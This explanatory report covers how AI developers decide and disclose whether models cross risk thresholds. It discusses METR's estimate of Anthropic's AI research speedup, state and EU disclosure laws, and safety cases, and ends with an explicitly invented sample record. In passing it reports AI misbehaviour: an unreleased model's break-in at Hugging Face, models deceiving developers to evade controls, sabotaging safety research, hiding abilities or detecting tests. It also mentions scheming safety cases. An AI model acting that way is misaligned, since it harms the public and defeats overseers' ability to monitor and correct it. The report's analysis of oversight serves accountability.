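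The choice of baseline could also change the answer. METR used the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to progress without significant AI contributions. If AI tools had already made Anthropic 10% faster during that period, the speedup over progress without those tools would be 1.9 × 1.1, or about 2.1. However, Anthropic has to use its fastest sustained rate as its baseline. If it once progressed 10% faster than METR's baseline over three model generations without much help from AI, the speedup would fall to about 1.7.

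The word "expect" in the threshold favours a finding that Anthropic has crossed it, because Anthropic doesn't have to measure a doubling of its old pace if it expects one soon. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it learned more.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, according to Mowshowitz. The public numbers are not enough to firmly confirm this or rule it out. The best estimate is below two in every row of the table, and the estimate that includes other developers' models is well below two, but every range includes two. For October, the published evidence best supports the classification that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold.

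Anthropic's policy requires the company to "determine" that a model meets the threshold, so "cannot rule it out" isn't enough. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both classified models as a precaution because of such doubts, OpenAI with Astra and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4. If Anthropic had done so again in August, the admission in its private report that a doubling was "plausible" would have been sufficient grounds.

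METR's estimate of 1.9 describes progress up to October, while the August report concerned models as of July 15. Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, so it could have been below the threshold in July and above it by autumn. This estimate therefore can't prove that the August decision was wrong. The figure of 1.97 is better evidence about that decision, because METR calculated it from numbers Anthropic already had when it published the report.

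### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a full assessment of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

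The missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data it received. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. The table's estimates depend on that percentage. If AI caused all of the acceleration, every estimate would be 1.9. If it caused only 60%, the estimate in the last row would fall to 1.4. Readers can compare the 1.9 with the public scores of released models, but they have almost no way to check the 80%.

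METR says that readers must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal for such an important question. This reliance is harder to accept because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. As METR acknowledges, readers can't weigh those interpretations or compare them with evidence from elsewhere, because they can't see the hidden evidence. Another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate, and the public could not have told which was right.

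This frustrated people on both sides of the debate. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought the assessment was "missing too much", and reports that Cotra also wanted far more concrete evidence. Critics had already questioned whether METR could check Anthropic while depending on its cooperation. METR's findings were unwelcome enough to suggest that it had not simply deferred to the company, but Anthropic still decided how much of the supporting evidence others could see.

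Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions the day METR published. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive, and that explaining what drove the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was warning about. He thought Anthropic had made the right choice but said it was still weighing the costs and benefits.

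McCandlish's argument is strong for techniques that a competitor could copy. If Anthropic has found a much more efficient way to train models, publishing it to support an estimate of acceleration would be reckless. The argument is weaker for information about Anthropic's own uncertainty. The company's admission that it might have exceeded a factor of two would not help anyone build a better model. Brinsa could quote that admission by November 10, so Anthropic had little safety reason to leave it out of the public report in August.

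McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, as NDTV notes. Under the company's policy, he and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. He is one of the people who can decide that a risk report omits too much for readers to assess it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so the commercial sensitivity he mentioned was especially high. This doesn't mean he acted in bad faith, but it is a good reason for someone else to judge the redactions.

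Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let lawmakers see the full text without giving it to competitors. Less drastically, Anthropic could let a second group of vetted researchers examine the same evidence and publish their own estimates of the speedup and AI's share of it. Readers would still have to trust people with access, but they could see whether two independent groups agreed.

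### The promised follow-up

In the same post, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how its progress compared with the thresholds in its policy. He also promised new measures to strengthen safety and security. Whether Anthropic has published the analysis is unconfirmed, so looking for it would be a sensible first step in checking the classification. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released four days after METR's assessment, includes a decision on automated research that Mowshowitz rejects. That decision covers one model, so it is narrower than the company-wide analysis McCandlish described.

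To settle the dispute, Anthropic would have to say which two paces it is comparing, what baseline period it uses, and how it separates AI's contribution from other causes. It could do this without revealing how it trains its models. It should also give a range as well as a best estimate, and say whether it still stands by the August finding. If it again reports only that the speedup is less than twofold, readers will need to know whether it disagrees with METR's measurements or is measuring something different.

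## What the law makes developers disclose, and to whom

METR could study Anthropic's data because the company invited it, and Anthropic decided how much METR could publish. California and the European Union now require developers to disclose some information about dangerous capabilities, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Under these laws, the public mostly gets a summary of the developer's decision, while the fuller argument and the evidence go to a regulator or stay with the company.

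### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe SB 53 as a lighter approach whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The duties that matter most for classifications apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with less revenue therefore has fewer duties, even if its model is very capable.

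Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses its thresholds, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be, or how certain a company must be before it places a model below one. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This partly addresses the unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found, though the law sets no standard for a good justification.

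The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. In this report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can comply without publishing any test scores, describing how it elicited the model's capabilities, or stating what result would have changed its conclusion.

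The law is stricter about when developers must publish the report than about what it must contain. The report is due by the time the developer deploys the model, and deploying means making the model available to any third party for a purpose other than mainly developing or evaluating it. If xAI had released Grok 4 under this law and the model met the computing threshold, publishing the card six weeks late would have been a violation. The definition also helps determine the deadline for staged releases such as Gemini 4 Carbon's. If Google gave cyber defenders the model to use in their work, the report was due the day they got access.

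The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. OpenAI's framework considers only harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the law covers some risks that the framework leaves out. However, the legal definition doesn't mention automated AI research, so a developer could argue that these duties don't apply to a dispute like the one over Anthropic's pace of progress unless its published framework covers it.

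### What only the state sees

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the public can't get them from the state.

SB 53 addresses the lack of system cards for internal models mainly by requiring developers to send the state a summary of their assessments. The office receives only a summary, and the law doesn't expressly give it any power to demand the full assessment or test the model. Readers who want to know about internal models still depend on voluntary publications such as Anthropic's risk reports.

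Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident qualify only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI probably had to report it only if that exception applied. From 2027, the office will publish an annual report containing anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

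### False statements, redactions and penalties

The law protects readers somewhat by banning false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company therefore doesn't violate these bans if it misjudges a model honestly and on reasonable grounds, but it may if it conceals a test result that contradicts its public claim.

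Developers may redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted originals for five years. Readers can check whether a report explains its redactions. The originals would help a later investigation, but the public has no right to see them.

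Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). That is small for these companies. Anthropic was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026, and a company earning that much takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that a company had misled people about a catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine.

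Employees may be a better source of evidence than anything the law makes companies publish. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General or federal authorities. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group who thought a classification breached the company's framework could report it, but the law wouldn't protect them if they told a journalist or an outside evaluator.

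Everyone else has few options. Every transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, but the law doesn't require the developer to answer. A reader can also publicly accuse a company of breaking the law, as one watchdog did within weeks of SB 53 taking effect.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so at a launch. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. The group argued that a High classification required special safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards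 in place.

OpenAI had already given its answer in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any internal use of a model with High cyber capability required the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

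The two readings lead to different results. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI had probably not met its own requirement. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models only after the fact, and it acknowledged in the card that this would not be enough for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's factual claim, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI replied that proxy tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, supported its view.

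OpenAI's defence is inconsistent even if its reading of the framework is right. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it treated that lack of evidence as a reason to leave the safeguards off. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about cybersecurity, its own reading would have required the safeguards.

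A court might not accept a framework's ambiguity as a complete defence. SB 53 makes an exception for statements made in good faith, but not for failing to comply with a published framework, which is a separate violation. The court would still have to decide what the framework required, and vague wording would help the company that wrote it.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and none has been confirmed since. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards for large-scale internal use. The attack involved a different model, so it doesn't prove the February complaint right, but it was close to the kind of harm those safeguards were meant to prevent.

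The complaint shows that an outsider can compare a company's system card with its framework and publicly identify a possible breach within days. The outsider can't see the internal tests, bring a case, or get a ruling on what a disputed sentence means. OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the framework, but the 2025 text still seemed to be in force in November 2026.

### The European Union's model report

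The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk". The usual computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

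A Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply to every provider. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says signatories get more legal certainty and less paperwork than companies that prove compliance in other ways. By August 2025, the European Commission (2025) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

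Before placing a model on the European market, a signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, according to the law firm BCLP. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) asks for much more reasoning than SB 53 does. The developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it, document its evaluations, and supply random samples of their inputs and outputs.

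The system cards that Reed and colleagues examined in 2025 lacked several of these items, so a regulator with a good model report could question a classification much more precisely than the public can.

The public sees far less than the AI Office does, and has no general right to the justification that the office receives. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The reporting deadline also applies only once a model reaches the market, so a model kept inside the company may never trigger it.

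The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission could use these powers to check a classification against the underlying evidence, but whether it has done so is unconfirmed.

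### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York and Illinois largely copied California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes similar definitions and thresholds in all three states. New York's RAISE Act adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

Illinois' law, SB 315, also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires summaries of risks from internal use to go to the state's emergency agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans (2026). Its major addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, mandatory from January 1, 2028. The law firm Latham & Watkins says this audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. Companies that break the law can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only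 the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

The auditor will check whether the developer complied with its obligations, which is different from checking whether it classified a model correctly. If a framework lets the company's leaders decide based on all the evidence, an auditor can confirm that they received the required reports and made a decision, but may have no basis for calling the decision wrong. Even so, the audit would check whether OpenAI follows its own commitments, which its voluntary programme of embedded assessors doesn't cover. In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could also ask to see how the company had interpreted its framework before anyone complained.

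LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), a summary of the bill, lists rules on auditors' access, record-keeping and the publication of results. What readers learn will depend on how much of each audit those rules make public. An annual audit will usually come too late to affect a release.

California's SB 53 does not require third-party audits. An earlier version would have required them annually from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, predicted in February that an audit requirement could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

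California has started by regulating auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws signed in September 2026. AB 1405 requires people who audit compliance with the state's AI laws to register from 2029, keep their reports for ten years and avoid conflicts of interest. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for its subject within the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for organisations that verify AI systems. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

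Under these rules, the developer still hires the auditor, which is the most basic conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, acknowledges this in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 encourages companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company that signs it and ignores it.

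### What each regime provides

The table compares what large developers must disclose under each regime.

| Regime | Decision | Argument | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Public, in summary, at release; for internal use, a summary goes only to the state | Public, but only as a summary of the assessment | No duty to publish or submit it | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue |
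| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | AI Office; the public may get a summary | AI Office, including why the risk is acceptable | AI Office, including samples from tests | AI Office, and outside evaluators for many models |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | A state office, with enforcement by the Attorney General |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Open to the auditor from 2028, under rules on access | An independent auditor each year from 2028; the Attorney General can sue |
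| White House accord | No duty | No duty | No duty | An outside auditor, if the company chooses to have one |

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the thinking behind SB 53. Governments that write rules too early may lock in bad policy, but those that wait for better evidence may leave society exposed. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators use the findings to write better rules.

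Singer and his co-writers regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate AI, make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also argue that early choices about implementation matter, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports. Three contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in those choices: one writer is now at Anthropic, another is at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is at OpenAI.

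SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims, though the argument for learning before regulating is reasonable. The emergency office can receive reports and the Attorney General can sue, but the law does not set up routine inspections of the tests behind a classification. If officials see only summaries, they will mostly learn the conclusions that companies chose to draw.

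In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that the laws set weak minimum standards for safety frameworks, require no independent check that companies follow their frameworks, and don't prevent companies from weakening them. Her best example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. According to Gallagher, this framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

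If she is right, Anthropic could break its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching SB 53's duty to comply. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply. A reader who wants to rely on the law therefore first needs to check which document the company has designated as its legal framework.

Another weak point is that SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves developers to decide what counts and to explain in their frameworks how they do so. In February 2026, an update to Google's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google at first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations covered the update.

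Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who wrote that the company's old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic gave in to it. But a law that enforces whatever a company promises could add to that pressure, or encourage the company to promise less. Gallagher recognises that audits alone wouldn't solve this, because a company can easily pass an audit against a weak framework. She would prefer an expert body, overseen by government, to write the standards, much as an independent board writes American accounting rules.

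Critics on the other side object that these laws burden companies without making anyone much safer. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, warn of an emerging patchwork of state laws, and the Trump administration has recommended that Congress override state AI laws. Dean Ball, the adviser to the Carnegie report who later joined OpenAI, argues more specifically against detailed rules, because he thinks the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. He arguably sees it as a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't try to define them.

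The complaint about cost is weak for the disclosure duties. Large developers already publish system cards, California accepts those cards as transparency reports, and the three states use nearly the same template. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, including its audit requirement, which suggests it finds the burden tolerable. Ball's argument is stronger, because models already score near the maximum on many of the tests developers relied on in 2025, and a law that required a particular test could have become useless within a year. But that is a reason not to fix test methods in law, not a reason to keep auditors from seeing the results.

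California may soon require more of developers. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released an expert group's recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the group also proposed broader incident reporting, a power to order dangerous models shut down in an emergency, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Mandatory independent testing would give the state evidence that doesn't come from the developer, which SB 53 does not provide. These are still proposals, and a company can comply with California's current law without letting outsiders check how it classified a model.

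## Writing a standard record of a threshold decision

Developers could make their decisions easier to check, without waiting for new laws, by recording each one in a standard form. Readers now have to piece each decision together from several documents, which makes it hard to compare companies' decisions. STREAM standardises how developers describe individual tests, but a record of the whole decision also has to cover the threshold, the argument from the tests to the conclusion, and any disagreement among the people who decided.

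### Proposals for what developers should share

*What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (METR, June 2025) gives METR's views on what information makes these risks visible. METR has separately proposed how to inform the public about the risk of losing control of AI.

METR's work with developers has produced two tools that would suit a standard record. The first is the "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI for its 2025 test of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of the model were not misleading. With a fixed list of questions, readers can see when a company skips an awkward subject and can compare its answers across models.

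METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four companies, also states near the top that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. This gives readers most of what they need to know about the redactions, and any developer could write a similar statement about its own documents.

Some information is most useful before the model exists. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies tell the public or trusted partners when a large training run will start and end, how much computing power and what data it will use, and how they will monitor it. They could also forecast how capable the model will be and whether it will approach a risk threshold. A series of these forecasts would show whether a developer tends to underestimate its models, as OpenAI did before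 the break-in at Hugging Face.

Any duty to share bad news gives a developer a reason not to look for it. A company that skips a difficult test has no worrying score to report, and it may look safer than a competitor that ran the test and published the result. A standard record can reduce this advantage if the developer has to list every condition in its threshold, including those it didn't test. But this only works for dangers the threshold mentions. A developer could still avoid investigating a new kind of danger without the record showing it.

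### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case is the most developed model for the reasoning part of a record. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted them. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* recommends safety cases for AI companies' policies and for government regulation.

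A safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published a template for one kind, a "cyber inability argument", in which a developer claims that its model can't do serious harm through hacking. The developer first works out how an attacker might use the model, then chooses test tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack. It presents the test results as evidence and argues that a model that fails these tasks couldn't help with a real attack.

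Feakins and colleagues object that one claim in the template, that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Suppose a model fails all 50 test tasks. This supports the claim only if an attacker would need those skills and the model really lacks them, and each of these conditions needs its own evidence. Even then, 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of about 6%, so the tests could not support a claim of "no risk".

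A good safety case also lists the doubts that remain. For example, a fault may be too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use, as Joshua Clymer explains in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 100,000, testers who run 3,000 conversations have a 3% chance of seeing it. If the public has a million conversations a day, it will happen about ten times a day. More tests of the same size won't remove this doubt, so the developer needs another argument, such as evidence that its monitors would catch the behaviour.

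Arguments from inability are also becoming harder to make. AISI, the UK institute, wrote in an earlier research plan that existing models lacked the capabilities for risks such as irreversible loss of control, so capability tests were enough. For more capable models, developers will have to argue that safeguards work or that the model won't try to cause harm, and researchers have less practice with such arguments. *Toward safety cases for AI scheming* sketches a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, but warns that the sketch lacks "crucial details" needed for a strong case.

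Feakins and colleagues' broadest criticism is that AI researchers tend to write safety cases at the end of development. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the case. An AI developer that trains a model, finds no problem in its tests and then writes an argument has skipped most of this process. For a threshold decision, the developer should start the record before training and enter the threshold, the forecast and the planned tests while it can still change its plans.

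### OpenAI's call for safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI said the documentation should ideally be a safety case, but called this an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

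OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which training cannot continue. It also recommends storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can later alter. Both measures would also improve the evidence for a classification, because they make it harder for a model to mislead its testers.

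The rules for approving a training run are stricter than those in OpenAI's framework for classifying models. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, says that several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Managers responsible for the run would also be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. It is odd that OpenAI would let one manager veto a training run but not let its whole Safety Advisory Group veto the classification of the finished model.

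The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use or release of a model. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar proposal to write separate "pretraining" safety cases, because decisions at one stage of development affect the risks at the next. But an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face, so a safety case written only for release would have come too late. The sensible compromise is to write one document and update it at each stage, so that the company can still see doubts recorded during training when it decides on release.

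By November 18, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. It also said its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, which does not commit the group to reviewing them. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI will publish any completed safety cases.

### Persuasive but unsound arguments

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the worry that people who set out to argue that a model is safe may fall into motivated reasoning and stop looking for reasons it isn't. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

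Engineers have long called this result "paper safety", meaning a document that approves a system without making anyone examine it. Feakins and colleagues accept that safety cases can fail in this way but think Greenblatt's objection applies to poor ones. They reply that people in established industries write a safety case by collecting evidence about risks throughout development, which is what Greenblatt wants. Clymer adds that most of the benefit of safety cases comes from clearer thinking, and says working on them taught him how to reduce risks from AI.

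These replies show that a safety case can be useful, but not that a company in a hurry will write a useful one. A document written to confirm a conclusion already reached takes less work than a real investigation, and can look much like one from outside. The best protection is to have someone else look for flaws in the safety case. Clymer and his co-writers suggested that reviewers also consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues point out that British defence authorities have rejected risk cases, which their inventors meant as a replacement for safety cases. That history is a reason to keep the safety case, but it hardly counts against having a second team challenge it.

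A short record is less persuasive than a hundred-page argument, which is an advantage because good writing can hide a weak step in the reasoning. Such a step is harder to hide when the developer has to put its decisive evidence in one row and the result that would have changed its mind in another.

### What to withhold, and from whom

A complete public record of a dangerous model could help someone misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, addresses this risk for biological tests in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts information into three tiers according to who should see it.

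| Who should see it | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, main findings and limitations; usually also the models tested, sample tasks and method of analysis |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, and how testers enhanced the model |
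| The developer and others who need the information to prevent harm, sometimes including government | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

The information that belongs in each tier can depend on the results. For example, a company would normally name the model it tested, but not if the name would point attackers to an unprotected model. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

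Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they enhanced a model for testing, but there was not enough agreement to put this in the public tier. As a compromise, the Forum suggests that developers might publish the number of hours they spent or the general kinds of tools they used, which would at least let readers distinguish a brief effort from a serious one.

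The Forum also reports an argument that developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability. This seems right, because there are fewer dangerous details to leak if the model truly lacks the ability, and a mistaken finding of "not crossed" is the more harmful error.

When a risk report omits information that readers need, Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if Anthropic itself has decided that a model crossed its threshold for automated research. Outsiders would have more use for that review when Anthropic says the model is below the threshold.

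Anthropic's permitted grounds for redaction, such as "intellectual property", also cover several reasons for secrecy. The Forum similarly cites misuse, proprietary interests and unwanted attention together to justify keeping training data private. A developer should give the specific reason for each redaction, because the reason determines who else can safely see the text.

If a passage is redacted because it could be misused, as with test questions about weapons or working attacks on software, the developer should keep it from the public but can usually show it to a vetted reviewer or a regulator. The reason for the redaction may expire, for example once the makers of the browser and operating system that OpenAI left unnamed have fixed the flaws. Dangerous biological knowledge can't be patched like software, so redactions of it may have to be permanent.

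A description of how a company protects its model's weights needs more careful handling, even with reviewers, because it would help a thief and each copy sent to a reviewer could be stolen. Reviewers can read it on the company's premises and report whether the protections worked in tests, without taking the details away.

Ordinary commercial secrecy protects a company's interests, for example by hiding the names of customers or the size of a team. Confidentiality agreements can protect those interests almost completely. Commercial secrecy is a poor reason to keep anything from a regulator, and it never justifies hiding how uncertain the company was about its conclusion.

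Anthropic redacted METR's assessment to avoid helping competitors. This reason is different because helping competitors can also harm the public. It is hard to find reviewers who don't also work with those competitors. A government body could do the review, or a company could bring in reviewers who agree not to work for its competitors for a fixed period.

### A one-page record for an invented model

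The form below is a new combination of these proposals, not an official template. It should start with the full text of the threshold, including definitions. For Anthropic's novel weapons threshold, for example, footnotes in the policy explain that a "well-resourced" team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, that the experts it lacks number in the hundreds worldwide, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A reader who saw only a summary would miss the 2023 baseline, which prevents a developer from arguing that its model adds little because competitors' current models already provide similar help.

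The company, Larkfield, and its model, Heron 4, are invented, and so are all the figures. Larkfield's threshold is a simplified version of Anthropic's.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Not crossed, December 1, 2026 |
| Threshold and version | Larkfield Safety Framework 2.3: "The model can replace a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team, at every stage of developing a novel biological weapon." Well-funded: up to $5 million and five recent PhDs |
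| Model version | Heron 4, November 9, with further training to stop it refusing. The released version refuses and has filters |
| Forecast before training | 10% chance of crossing (August 3) |
| Condition 1: replaces a specialist | Ten teams with the model averaged 4.1 out of 10 for feasible plans. Ten teams with a specialist and no model averaged 6.8. Standard deviation 1.5 in both groups; difference 2.7, 95% interval 1.3 to 4.1 |
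| Condition 2: at every stage | Not tested in a laboratory |
| Argument | A team that can't plan the work as well as a specialist can't use the model to replace one |
| Result that would have changed the decision | An interval that reached below 1 point (set on October 20, before the study) |
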